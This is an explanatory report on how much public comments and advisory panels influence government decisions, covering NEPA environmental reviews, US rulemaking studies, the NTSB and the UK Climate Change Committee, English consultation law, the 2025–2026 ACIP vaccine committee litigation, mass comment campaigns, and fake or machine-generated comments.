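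The agency keeps a good deal of control. According to *Public Comment Periods and Federal Environmental Impact Statements*, it appoints the people who write the statement, and they decide which ideas from scoping enter the draft and how much weight each comment deserves. The agency can also conclude from the short assessment that it needs no full statement. The FDA did this with a genetically modified salmon, relying on an assessment that the fish's developer had prepared, so the public never got a draft statement to comment on. Eleven senators and 28 representatives urged the FDA to suspend its approval process until it had involved the public more.

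### Options on paper

A draft with several alternatives gives commenters something specific to ask for. *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (2025), a paper on software for sorting comments, reproduces part of a letter about the Bureau of Land Management's plan for solar power on public land in the American West. The bureau preferred Alternative 3, which opened 22 million acres to developers. The commenter asked for Alternative 5, which steered developers to already disturbed land near transmission lines. The bureau had already worked out this alternative and studied its effects, so the commenter did not have to design a solar policy. The bureau could not easily dismiss the request as impractical, and could grant it without starting again.

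For ordinary regulations, McElfish points out, an agency usually publishes a single proposal and can't easily add a new option later, because the proposal must foreshadow the final rule. Scoping in an environmental review, by contrast, lets outsiders add an option before the agency has written anything.

McElfish once represented a town that was worried about a new railway to a power station. The company eventually built a route suggested during scoping by an apple farmer, who knew the land better than its engineers did. Comments on a draft can matter too. In 2009 a retired test pilot found mathematical errors in a 1,500-page draft about introducing foreign oysters to Chesapeake Bay, which had understated the risks of some alternatives by several orders of magnitude. McElfish advocates for the law and chose cases that show it at its best, so they illustrate how comments can work but not how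 often they do.

### How often decisions change

The best available count comes from *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues, 2025), which examined 108 impact statements spanning 22 years. It looked for changes in the agency's plans and noted whether the agency attributed them to public comments. It concluded that comments had led to substantive changes in 62% of cases.

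| What changed | Statements with the change | Agency credited comments |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | 78 of 108 | 69 |
| Mitigation plans | 45 of 108 | 45 |
| Preferred alternative | 21 of 104 | 21 |

Some percentages in the paper's abstract do not fit these counts. The 64% for alternatives matches the 69 changes that agencies credited to comments, and the 42% for mitigation matches the 45. But the abstract reports "an entirely new preferred alternative" in 11% of cases, while 21 of 104 is 20%. Eleven per cent of 108 would be about 12 statements. Perhaps agencies chose an option missing from the draft in those 12 cases and switched to one already in it in the other nine, but the abstract doesn't define either figure. The overall 62% is also lower than the 64% for alternatives alone, so it may leave out some changed alternatives that were not considered substantive. The safest summary is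 that agencies changed their preferred option in between a tenth and a fifth of cases, and changed something in roughly three out of five.

These figures rely on the agencies' own explanations, which probably give comments too much credit. *What are the Differences between a Final Environment Impact Statement* (2008), guidance from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, lists other reasons a final statement may differ from the draft: staff elsewhere in the agency may have reviewed the draft, new studies may have come in, or the agency may not have picked its preferred alternative until after the draft. Yet agencies credited comments for every change in mitigation and every new preferred alternative. An agency that expects a lawsuit has a reason to show that it listened. "Comments" may also include letters from other public bodies, some with legal power over the project, since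 the Department of Energy tells its staff to seek comments from federal agencies, state authorities and tribes as well as the public. A change that followed a warning from a permitting authority is weak evidence of local residents' influence.

Still, agencies did not credit commenters automatically. They gave other reasons, or none, for nine of the 78 changes to alternatives. When an agency does name comments as the reason for a new route, its explanation is at least on record, and opponents can check it.

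Ulibarri and colleagues used a different method and reached a much less encouraging conclusion. They studied 27 water and energy projects in California whose final statements appeared between 2012 and 2017. Software sorted the sentences of the draft statements, final statements and comments into seven subjects, including water, habitat, climate change and social and cultural effects. The researchers reasoned that if officials had taken the comments seriously, the final statements should give a larger share of their text to the subjects that commenters cared about. They found no substantive change in emphasis between drafts and finals, although the typical final statement was 23 pages longer.

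Both studies can be right because they measured different things. Suppose the Bureau of Land Management had switched from Alternative 3 to Alternative 5. The draft already analysed both, so the switch could have affected millions of acres while changing only a few pages, and the share of text on habitat would have stayed about the same. Ulibarri and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the breadth of attention to each subject, not its depth. They also left out the appendices, where agencies usually put their replies. The California result still counts against the idea that comments lead agencies to investigate different problems. Commenters seem to have had more success changing a project than changing the agency's view of which effects deserve attention.

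Neither study captures changes that an agency makes before it publishes a draft. A full statement takes so much work that agencies sometimes scale down a project to avoid needing one, according to Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?*. Agencies also hired biologists and other specialists to write the statements, who may have argued inside the agency for less harmful plans. The reviews therefore affect some projects on which the public never comments.

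### Ordinary rulemaking

Federal agencies must also take comments on most new regulations, and courts expect them to answer significant comments. In *When Will They Listen?*, Rutgers professor Stuart Shapiro studied 12 regulations, each with an economic impact of at least $100 million, on which commenters had raised 708 issues. Agencies made changes on 42% of the issues. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded most often, at 54%. Agencies accepted 38% of requests for substantive changes, 29% of economic arguments and 14% of legal arguments, although legal arguments drew the longest replies. It made no difference whether one commenter or several had raised an issue.

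A rate of 38% suggests that comment periods are more than a formality, but Shapiro gives two reasons for caution. Agencies may "over-propose", publishing a stricter rule than they want so that they can retreat from it and look responsive. They may also look for concessions that leave the main part of the rule unchanged. In both cases the final text differs from the draft, but the policy is close to what the agency wanted.

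A much larger data set shows a similar pattern. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments on US federal rules from 2016 to 2026 and used language models to match them with the agencies' replies. Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. In the remaining cases, they only acknowledged the comment, or the models classed the outcome as unclear or irrelevant. The models linked only about 18% of all comments to a reply, partly because huge numbers of them were near-identical letters. When the researchers grouped similar letters together, the share with a reply ranged from 27% to 87%, depending on the agency. Mass campaigns rarely change much. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* reports that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) usually answered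 them but made no substantive changes in response.

Spangher and colleagues also looked for commenters' own words in the final rules. When a comment matched a provision the agency had added, the agency used the comment's wording 26% of the time, compared with 10.8% for provisions it had modified. Shared wording is better evidence of influence than agreement alone, because an official is less likely to choose the same phrase independently. But these rates cover only provisions that changed, and more than half of the proposed provisions carried over into the final rules.

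Much of the influence on a regulation comes before the public sees a draft. Holm and Goodwin (2025) cite research that found extensive influence by organised interests before and during the formal comment stage. If a company persuades officials to leave a requirement out of the proposal, comparing the draft with the final text will not reveal its influence. Outsiders who want the requirement added then have to persuade an agency that has already settled on a text and must defend it.

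Holm and Goodwin also found that organised groups tended to submit enormous comments that seemed designed to fill the record for a future lawsuit. The legal scholar E. Donald Elliott has argued that the comment process is now "primarily a method for compiling a record for judicial review", as quoted in *COVID-19 pediatric vaccine authorization, FDA authority, and individual misperception of risk*. He argues that an agency that really wants advice asks for it in other ways.

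### What the threat of a lawsuit adds

Lawsuits over large projects are common. Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, studied 355 transport and energy projects whose agencies completed full environmental impact statements between 2010 and 2018. Opponents challenged 28% of them in court before construction, and 89% of those cases included a claim under NEPA. Nearly two-thirds of solar projects faced lawsuits, as did half of the pipelines, 38% of wind projects and 31% of transmission lines.

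Xuereb cites a study that found about one lawsuit for every 450 NEPA decisions. This rate is lower than Bennon and Wilson's because it covers all the government's decisions, including tens of thousands of minor ones that nobody would bother to contest, while Bennon and Wilson looked only at big projects with full environmental impact statements. Their higher rate is more relevant to an official planning a solar farm.

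A judge can halt a project until the agency repairs its statement, much as British courts can strike down a decision after an unfair consultation. But the agency usually wins. The government lost only about 18% of NEPA cases in the study that Xuereb cites, even counting plans that agencies withdrew voluntarily as losses. Environmental plaintiffs have lost all 18 of the NEPA cases the Supreme Court has decided, according to Lazarus (2025). The threat of a lawsuit works mostly because a case takes 23 months on average, so opponents can impose a serious burden even if they lose.

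McElfish, who spent years in environmental practice, describes how the risk of a lawsuit can help agency officials win internal arguments they might otherwise lose. Officials who think a project needs another fish study, or that a less attractive alternative deserves a closer look, can warn their superiors that a court may ask about it. A comment about the missing study helps them because it goes on the record and the agency has to address it.

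### Delay and cost

Critics argue that this makes projects slow and expensive. Full statements took 4.5 years on average, according to figures Xuereb cites, and they have grown much longer. In the summer of 1971, state highway departments drafted 423 statements, most of them under 15 pages, Bennon and Wilson report. The median draft in Ulibarri and colleagues' sample was 475 pages long, excluding appendices. Agencies add material partly to protect themselves in court. The added length works against the purpose of consultation, because most residents don't have time to read such long documents and so can't comment usefully on them.

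The comment period accounts for little of the delay. Forty-five days is under 3% of 4.5 years, though scoping and replies add to it. *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation*, by Ruple, Pleune and Heiny, reviewed more than 41,000 US Forest Service decisions over 16 years. A full statement took a median of 2.8 years, and the main cause of delay was a shortage of staff or expertise, according to Forest Policy Pub's *PALS database hits the permitting reform big time* (2022). In an Arizona newspaper, Stava, Emerson and colleagues wrote that investment in permitting offices and better coordination between agencies had helped cut review times by 28% in recent years, without shorter comment periods. They openly support public discussion, and did their study to test the complaint that it wastes time.

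Critics have a stronger point about the cost of avoiding lawsuits. Planners of Boston's "Big Dig", a huge motorway tunnel project, signed more than 1,500 mitigation agreements, partly to stay out of court, and these made up about half of the total cost. The project's price rose from $2.6 billion to nearly $15 billion, and it finished eight years late. Xuereb replies that it also eased congestion and created 300 acres of green space. Much of this disagreement is about values, because researchers measuring consultation count a new park or a quieter route as influence, while critics measuring delay count it as a cost. The critics' case is strongest against opponents who sue to exhaust a developer rather than to improve a project, but court records can't be used to tell how many do so. Bennon and Wilson found more lawsuits and more cancellations in energy sectors that rely on private money, but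 this does not show that the lawsuits caused the cancellations.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Supreme Court made environmental reviews harder to challenge in court with its ruling in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. Its impact statement ran to more than 3,600 pages but did not fully analyse the extra drilling the railway might encourage or the extra refining on the Gulf Coast. A Colorado county and several environmental groups sued, and an appeals court threw out the approval. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that judges must give agencies substantial deference on how much detail a statement needs, and that an agency need not study the effects of other projects separate in time or place.

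The ruling did not change the duty to publish a statement or take comments, but it weakened some comments considerably. If residents now object that a pipeline will lead to more drilling elsewhere, the agency can reply that the drilling is a separate project, and a court will probably accept that answer. The ruling's effect on who wins is harder to detect, since agencies already won most cases. In the 2025 rulings that the National Association of Environmental Professionals counted, agencies won 12 cases over full statements and partly won two others.

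The government also removed the regulations that had set out the public's role. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House office, had written them for all agencies. In November 2024 an appeals court said that the council had never had power to issue binding rules, because its authority came from a 1977 presidential order, not Congress, according to Axios' *Bombshell NEPA court ruling riles the Hill* (2024). The council repealed the regulations from 11 April 2025 through an interim final rule, which an agency issues without first publishing a proposal, and invited comments afterwards. The final version, in January 2026, was identical to the interim one, according to The National Law Review's *CEQ Formally Repeals NEPA Regulations* (2026).

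No government-wide regulation now requires an agency to publish a draft environmental impact statement for comment or to respond to the comments it receives. Section 107(c) of NEPA, which Congress added in 2023, still requires an agency to ask for public comment when it gives notice that it will prepare a full statement. This guarantees a chance to comment during scoping, when people can still propose alternatives, but not later, when they can see the agency's analysis and preferred option. Whether they can comment on a draft depends mainly on each agency's own procedures.

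More than a dozen agencies changed their procedures under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) through interim final rules in 2025, and over 200 organisations objected, according to *Conservation, Environmental Justice, Tribal, and Civil Rights Organizations Submit Comment Letter*, published by Earthjustice. Earthjustice, which takes environmental cases to court, argued separately that the Interior Department's version unlawfully weakened the public's role and that NEPA itself requires agencies to reply to comments. Environmental groups have since challenged Interior's procedures in court. If they win on the duty to reply, that duty would no longer depend on regulations that a president can withdraw.

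Some agencies still consult on drafts. The U.S. Navy invited comments on one draft from 2 March to 1 May 2026, 15 days longer than usual, according to its *Public Comments* page. In June the EPA proposed changes to its own procedures that it described as minor (Guillén, 2026, *EPA floats changes to NEPA implementation rules*).

The larger loss may come from projects that never reach a draft. According to Greene's *DHS NEPA Procedures* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security expects to use categorical exclusions more often under procedures it proposed in November 2026. Project sponsors can also pay 125% of the expected cost of a review to speed it up, under a provision Congress added in July 2025. The Breakthrough Institute, which supports faster permitting, describes the framework that gave the law its force as "largely dismantled" in *The NEPA Everyone Is Arguing About Doesn’t Exist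 Anymore*. Stava and colleagues' 62% comes from full statements under that framework. If agencies write fewer of them, the same rate of change will affect fewer projects, and agencies will have less reason to scale down a plan to avoid one.

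## Advice that the law makes hard to ignore

The duty to answer comments on environmental reviews rested on regulations that the White House withdrew in 2025. A legislature can write firmer obligations into statute. It can require ministers to answer their advisers by a set date, or it can give the advice automatic effect, for example by making insurers pay for a treatment once a panel has recommended it. Courts can also strike down a decision that followed an unfair consultation. Automatic effect is the hardest of these for a government to avoid, and a written reply is the easiest for it to provide.

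### A reply by a set date

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes, rail collisions and other serious transport accidents, but it can't regulate anyone. It sends safety recommendations to whoever could act on them. Since 1974, federal law has required the Secretary of Transportation to answer each recommendation to the department in writing within 90 days and say whether the department will adopt it in full, in part or not at all. The department must give a timetable for what it adopts and reasons for what it refuses, and the public can read both. This kind of arrangement is called "comply or explain".

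The NTSB then grades the answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and it can keep a recommendation open for years. It has issued more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967 and has long reported that recipients adopt over 80% of them. This agreement rate is a limited test of the 90-day rule, because the NTSB itself decides what counts as adoption and many recipients, such as airlines, manufacturers and state governments, have no legal duty to reply. A better test would compare recipients who must answer with those who need not.

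One rail recommendation took half a century to carry out. After two trains collided head-on in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, the NTSB began pressing for equipment that stops a train automatically when the crew makes a mistake. For decades the department did not order railways to install it nationwide. Congress did so in October 2008, a month after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished the work at the end of 2020. A department can meet its duty to respond by sending a letter, but when Congress wanted to act, it had a long public record of what the NTSB had asked for.

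The UK's Climate Change Committee, a panel mainly of scientists and economists, works under a stricter version of the rule. The Climate Change Act 2008 requires the government to set legally binding caps on national emissions, called carbon budgets, for successive five-year periods. Ministers must get the committee's advice on the level of each budget and publish their reasons if they choose a different level. The committee also reports to Parliament on progress every summer, and the government must respond by 15 October. MPs can then question a minister if the response is late or lacks detail.

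Ministers set all of the first six carbon budgets, which run to 2037, at the level the Climate Change Committee recommended. They have been much slower to adopt the policies needed to meet them. In its 2024 progress report, the committee found credible plans for only about a third of the emissions cuts required to reach the UK's 2030 target. Ministers risk little by accepting a cap that starts twelve years later, whereas a rule on home heating annoys voters within months. The committee may also recommend levels that it thinks ministers can accept, which would make the record on budgets even weaker evidence of its influence.

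The budgets have had more force than the advice on how to meet them. After environmental groups sued, the High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that the government's plans for meeting the budgets were unlawful. A minister who gives the committee a weak answer about heat pumps, for example, runs little risk of such a ruling.

### A judge who can order a fresh start

English law imposes no general duty to consult, but a public body that does consult must do so properly. The test comes from a 1985 case, *Gunning*, over school closures in the London borough of Brent. The body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage. It must give enough reasons for people to consider the proposals intelligently, allow them adequate time to respond, and conscientiously take their answers into account before it decides.

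These four Gunning principles nearly ban symbolic consultation, since a body that has already made up its mind breaks the first and probably the last. But courts let a public body have a preferred option, and a closed mind is hard to prove, so claimants often do better by showing that the consultation paper was inadequate. The Supreme Court endorsed the principles in 2014, when it ruled that Haringey, another London borough, had consulted unlawfully. The council had consulted on cutting help with council tax for poorer residents without explaining the alternatives it had rejected, such as raising the tax or drawing on its reserves. The court declined to order a new consultation.

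The best-known ruling on a national policy concerned nuclear power. In 2003 the government decided against proposing new nuclear power stations and promised the "fullest public consultation" before any decision to build them. In January 2006 it opened a twelve-week consultation on energy, and in July it announced that new reactors had a part to play. Greenpeace won a court challenge against the government in February 2007. The judge found that the consultation paper had been suitable for identifying issues but not for deciding such a question. It contained almost no substantive information on the cost of new reactors or the disposal of their waste, the two problems the government had stressed in 2003.

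Tony Blair, then prime minister, responded that the ruling would change the consultation but not the policy. The government consulted again from May to October 2007 with a much fuller document, which stated the government's preliminary view that companies should be allowed to build new nuclear power stations. Greenpeace and several other groups pulled out because they thought ministers had already decided. In January 2008, eleven months after the judgment, the government approved the new stations.

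The ruling gave the public better information and delayed the government by most of a year. It had no visible effect on the decision, because a judge who reviews the process can't choose the policy. American courts face much the same limit when they order an agency to correct an environmental statement. Officials who remember the Greenpeace case may consult earlier and more honestly to avoid a repeat, but that kind of influence is hard to detect.

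### When coverage follows the vote

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. Working groups review the evidence and draft proposals, the committee votes in public, and the CDC director adopts, changes or rejects the result. ACIP is unusual because the law ties vaccine coverage to its recommendations. Private insurers must cover a recommended vaccine at no cost to the patient, Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, must cover it too, and veterans' benefits follow the same schedule, according to federal judge Brian Murphy's *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The Vaccines for Children programme, which serves children from poorer families, buys from a list that the committee itself draws up, a power it has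 had since 1993, according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026).

Insurers have to act on the committee's recommendation only after the CDC director adopts it, but nobody then has to pass a law or find money in a budget. In 1991 the committee recommended vaccinating all babies against hepatitis B at birth. Childhood cases fell from 16,000 a year to fewer than 20, according to the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2026). The academy, which represents children's doctors, was suing the government when it gave these figures, and it credited the recommendation with the whole fall.

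### What the Federal Advisory Committee Act covers

ACIP and the FDA's panels work under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which Congress passed in 1972 because advisory committees had multiplied and often worked out of public view. Each committee needs a written charter and must normally announce its meetings, hold them in public and keep minutes. Its membership must be "fairly balanced" in both the points of view represented and the work it has to do. The agency must also ensure that neither the official who appoints the members nor any special interest inappropriately influences the advice.

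Under the act, officials don't have to follow the advice unless another law requires it, and they usually don't have to answer it. But when a committee advises the president, he must tell Congress within a year what he proposes to do about its public recommendations, or why he will do nothing. For most committees, then, the act is weaker than the 90-day rule for transport safety. It also doesn't require agencies to ask their advisers any particular question, and it doesn't protect members from dismissal. Working groups that report to the full committee can normally meet in private.

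"Fairly balanced" has no formula either. Until December 2025, the government required agencies to write a membership balance plan describing the mix of expertise a committee needed and how officials would find it. ACIP still had such a plan, and it became important evidence in court.

### How the vaccine committee changed

On 27 May 2025 Kennedy, the health secretary, ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children. Nobody consulted ACIP. The CDC carried out only part of the order, removing the recommendation for pregnant women but keeping the vaccine on the children's schedule under "shared clinical decision-making", where doctor and family decide together. For a routine vaccine the default is to vaccinate, while in the shared category "there is no default", according to CDC guidance quoted in HHS's *Request for Information* (2026).

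On 9 June Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the committee. He announced the first replacements two days later and appointed more in September and January. He also removed representatives of medical associations from the working groups, calling the associations special interests. The new committee voted for three sets of changes that later ended up in court:

| Meeting | What the committee recommended |
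|---|---|
| June 2025 | Flu vaccines without thimerosal, a preservative that contains mercury |
| September 2025 | COVID vaccination as a shared decision for adults and children, no longer routine |
| December 2025 | Hepatitis B vaccination as an individual decision for babies whose mothers test negative, including the dose at birth (8 votes to 3) |

The CDC changed its schedules to match all three ACIP votes. Kennedy had by then chosen every member, so the agreement is almost no evidence of whether the committee influenced him. On 5 January 2026 Jim O'Neill, the CDC's acting director under Kennedy, cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11 after President Trump asked for a schedule closer to those of other countries. ACIP had no part in that decision as a whole, although an assessment supporting it cited two of the committee's votes.

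The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued over the COVID order in July 2025 and later widened the case. On 16 March 2026 Murphy gave them most of what they wanted while the case continued, suspending the January schedule, the committee's votes and 13 of its 15 appointments. The June 2024 childhood schedule came back into effect, according to Georgetown CCF's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee and Changes to Childhood* (2026). Murphy gave no relief on the original COVID order, reasoning that either it was not a final decision that a court could review or later changes to the schedule had probably superseded it. He did not decide which.

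Murphy held that the CDC could not rewrite the schedule without involving ACIP, because Congress had named the committee in several laws and those references would mean nothing if the director could ignore it. He found that at most six of the 15 members had meaningful experience with vaccines. Two of those six had joined in late February, after the plaintiffs filed their motion, and he assumed they were qualified. Selecting members had historically taken about two years and involved open nominations, letters of recommendation and conflict-of-interest forms. Kennedy's process had taken less than four months on the most generous reading, and the department had published no official call for candidates.

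Murphy suspended 13 members, although he judged only nine of them to lack the right expertise, because he held that the appointment process had tainted the whole committee. He refused to ban meetings or choose acceptable members himself, since balancing a committee is the agency's job. He also did not reinstate the 17 people whom Kennedy had dismissed.

### Who stopped the committee from working

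The government appealed only the ruling on the 13 appointments, not those on the schedule and the votes. The Department of Justice's *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026) begins, "A single district judge has frozen the architecture of the national immunization system." With two members left, ACIP lacks the quorum it needs to vote, so it can't add, change or withdraw a recommendation for any vaccine. In 2025, it voted on flu vaccines in June and the CDC adopted the result in August, in time for autumn. A new flu vaccine licensed in 2026 would have no such route to coverage.

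The department also argues that courts should not review the appointments. A judge can normally set aside only an agency's final action, one with legal consequences, and a recommendation binds nobody until the CDC director adopts it. Appointing the people who vote on that recommendation comes even earlier. The department warns that if judges can assess each member's credentials, they could do the same for advisory committees across the government.

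The academy answers that the order leaves Kennedy free to appoint a lawful committee. In its brief, it notes that the government does not claim on appeal that the suspended committee was balanced, and predicts that reinstating it would give a "patina of regularity" to changes Kennedy already wants. Both sides cite the same executive order, published in June 2026, which directs the CDC and ACIP to bring the childhood schedule into line with those of comparable countries. The government cites it as a reason to get the committee working quickly, while the academy sees it as an instruction the committee would be expected to carry out.

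In 2025 the Supreme Court decided a case about a similar panel whose advice also triggers insurance coverage, and Murphy asked whether that ruling had taken ACIP outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act. To keep the act's protection, the plaintiffs replied that ACIP was still mainly advisory and that its recommendations took effect only once the CDC director adopted them. The government now uses that concession against them, arguing that if the director's decision causes the harm, a judge should suspend that decision and leave the appointments alone.

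Three appeal judges heard the case in Boston on 6 October 2026. The government's lawyer said Kennedy feared a court would block any new appointments too, according to *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026). Chief Judge David Barron said the order did not explain why suspending the appointees was justified, and that he could not easily tell what harm the suspension was meant to prevent. Murphy had called the question of harm a close one. He had relied largely on doctors' unpaid time counselling patients and on what medical associations spent helping their members cope with the changes, and those harms come more directly from the new schedule than from the panel's membership.

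Georgetown Law's record of the filings in the appeal, *American Academy of Pediatrics et al v Kennedy et al*, showed no ruling in late October. By then ACIP had cancelled two meetings, and Raymond expected it to cancel a third, due that month. Stobbe (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy*, that decisions on vaccine recommendations had stopped.

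Both sides are partly right about the paralysis. Murphy knew that his order would stop the existing committee, and wrote that it could hardly meet without nearly all its members. But the order didn't bar new appointments, and in 2025 Kennedy had taken only two days to dismiss the full committee and name the first members of a new one. The health department was accepting nominations until 31 December 2026, according to IDSA Reporter. Medical societies have published their own vaccine schedules in the meantime. Jason Goldman, a past president of the American College of Physicians, which is one of the plaintiffs, called this "a Band-Aid" because the societies lack the resources to replace ACIP.

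### Does legal force attract capture?

The case suggests that officials gain more from controlling a panel when its vote has more power. Murphy's ruling on the January schedule strengthens that incentive, because if the CDC can't change the schedule without ACIP, a secretary who wants a different one has to win the committee over or replace it. The other bodies provide a rough test of this pattern.

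| Body | What its advice sets off | Who appoints members | What politicians have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | A written answer within 90 days | The president, with Senate approval | President Trump dismissed the vice-chair in May 2025 |
| Climate Change Committee | A response to Parliament, and reasons for any different carbon budget | The UK's national governments | Left the committee without a permanent chair for about two years; the Conservatives, in opposition, promised in 2025 to repeal the Climate Change Act |
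| ACIP | Insurance coverage and government purchases, once adopted | The health secretary | Kennedy replaced all 17 members |
| FDA panel on compounding | Nothing | Federal health officials | Officials rebuilt it before the July 2026 vote on peptides |

The FDA panel doesn't fit the lesson, because officials rebuilt it even though its votes aren't binding. A favourable vote was useful as political cover. The NTSB dismissal doesn't fit well either, because Trump was removing Democratic members from many independent agencies at the time, probably for reasons that had little to do with the NTSB's advice.

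Legal force does not lead to capture on its own. ACIP had controlled the list for Vaccines for Children for more than 30 years before a health secretary replaced the whole committee. Secretaries had the power to do this throughout, since they both appoint and dismiss the members. By contrast, British ministers share appointments to the Climate Change Committee with the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Opponents of that committee have targeted the law itself, which is slower, more public and requires a majority in Parliament. These are only four bodies, and there are reasons for what happened to each that have nothing to do with legal force. The evidence therefore fits a narrower claim, that legal force raises the value of controlling a panel, while the rules on appointment and dismissal determine how easy it is to control.

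Courts enforce the Gunning principles, so officials cannot weaken them by capturing a panel. A government can still comply with the principles and keep its policy, as the UK government did on nuclear power.

An official who can't control a panel may also narrow its role or seek advice elsewhere. A new ACIP charter in June 2026 narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines and put more weight on other ways of preventing disease, according to IDSA Reporter. Critics quoted in CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access* fear that it will help Kennedy limit access. In August, while the committee could not vote, the health department asked the public whether to change the categories of vaccine recommendation, with replies due by 20 September. Unlike a committee, an open call for comments does not need a balanced membership or produce a vote that officials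 must explain rejecting. The same month, Kennedy was looking for new members for the National Vaccine Advisory Committee, a separate panel that had last met in 2024, according to Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026).

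## Who takes part and how their answers are read

People decide for themselves whether to answer an open call for comment. Because of this self-selection, the replies may differ a good deal from what the public thinks.

People can respond to a consultation only if they know about it. US agencies publish their requests for comment in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, which few people outside government and lobbying read. In Britain, researchers brought together 144 members of the public in 2025 and found that few knew much about consultations. One participant thought that "only the savvy people would know", according to *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* by Nesta, a research and innovation foundation.

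Replying also takes time, and people are more likely to do it when a proposal affects them strongly. Suppose a rule would badly hurt 10,000 people in a country of a million and slightly help everyone else. If 5% of those it hurts reply, and 0.01% of those it helps, the government receives 500 replies against the rule and 99 for it. About 83% of the replies then come from 1% of the population. The government has learned that some people face serious harm, which is useful, but it would be wrong to conclude that 83% of the public objects.

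Companies, trade associations and national campaign groups avoid most of these obstacles because they employ people to watch for proposals and lawyers to answer them. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, analysed 88,925 comments on five US climate and energy rules. Individuals sent about 98% of the comments, but most of these were copied from fewer than ten templates, nearly all about climate change in general. Organisations wrote much longer comments on costs, energy prices and legal authority, including a 43-page comment from the gas industry.

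*Ohio v. EPA* (2024) gave companies that expect to sue even more reason to fill the record in this way. In that case, the Supreme Court halted an air pollution rule because the agency had probably failed to answer one industry objection properly. Holm and Goodwin expect the ruling to encourage more of these comments.

Accounts of daily life have little legal protection of this kind. One man wrote that he had commuted by bicycle for more than 40 years and that drivers were making it harder, then pasted in a campaign's form letter about emissions. Only he could supply the information in his own paragraph, but that was the part an agency could most safely ignore. Holm and Goodwin found few such accounts, though they searched for technical terms and so may have missed some.

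### Mass comment campaigns

Campaign groups try to make up for individuals' lack of expertise by submitting many comments. The EPA study described by the GW Regulatory Studies Center covered about 1,000 mass comment campaigns on 21 proposed rules from 2012 to 2016. The letters averaged 223 words. The median campaign had 408 submissions, but a few very large ones raised the average to 10,487.

The researchers compared 720 campaigns with 417 comments that companies and other organisations had written themselves. They checked whether the EPA mentioned each campaign or comment in its published replies, and whether the final rule made the requested changes on five points, including who it covered, when it took effect and how firms had to report.

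| | Mass campaigns | Organisations' own comments |
|---|---|---|
| EPA acknowledged the comment | 81% | 79% |
| Average number of references to it | 3 | 14 |
| Requested changes matched actual changes | 26% | 42% |

The EPA acknowledged campaigns as often as organisations' comments but discussed them much less. *Lost in the flood?* (Balla, Beck and colleagues, 2022), a fuller version of the study, covers 1,049 campaigns and finds that the agency cited them at lower rates than other comments.

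The gap between 26% and 42% does not prove that the EPA favoured companies. Regulated firms mostly asked for lighter duties or later deadlines, while most campaigns by advocates of regulation asked for stricter rules. An agency may find it easier to grant a delay than to tighten a rule whose costs it has already estimated.

The same group often sends both form letters and a lawyer's submission, so comparing the two may also be the wrong test. *Policy Influence*, a study of pressure campaigns in US rulemaking, therefore examined whether whole coalitions got what they wanted. It found little evidence that campaigns directly raised a coalition's chances of success. Campaigns did make members of Congress more likely to get involved, and coalitions with more legislators behind them won more often. But public interest groups ran most of the campaigns, while legislators sided disproportionately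 with business-led coalitions.

Political weight may matter less than it seems. In *Why Comment?*, Kinnard (2026) found that from 2010 to 2022 the US securities regulator responded more to members of Congress when their comments were better argued, but no more to committee chairs or members of the majority party than to other members.

### Fake and machine-written comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

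| Who sent them | Fake comments | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing firms working on a campaign that broadband companies funded | 8.5 million | For repeal |
| A 19-year-old college student using automated software | 7.7 million | Against repeal |
| Unknown senders using invented names | 1.6 million | Against repeal |

The marketing firms were supposed to find people who supported repeal, sometimes by offering gift cards or entry into prize draws. Most faked the consent and put real people's names on comments those people had never seen. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud. The student used software to generate false names and addresses.

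The FCC repealed the net neutrality rules in December 2017, much as it had proposed in May. The agency said in its order that comments without substance had not stopped it from finding and answering the material issues. The fake comments probably didn't change the decision, but they made up about 80% of the total, so nobody could use the counts to judge which side had more support.

Many of the fake comments from 2017 shared wording, which helped investigators group them. Language models can remove that clue by writing each comment differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, submitted 1,001 machine-written comments on an Idaho Medicaid proposal to a federal website. They made up more than half of all comments on the proposal, and people did no better than chance at telling them from real ones. Weiss then told the government and withdrew them.

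In June 2025 the board of southern California's air quality agency voted 7 to 5 against rules to cut sales of gas furnaces and water heaters. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that opponents had sent more than 20,000 comments through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-powered campaign software. Agency staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders, and at least three said they had not written to the agency.

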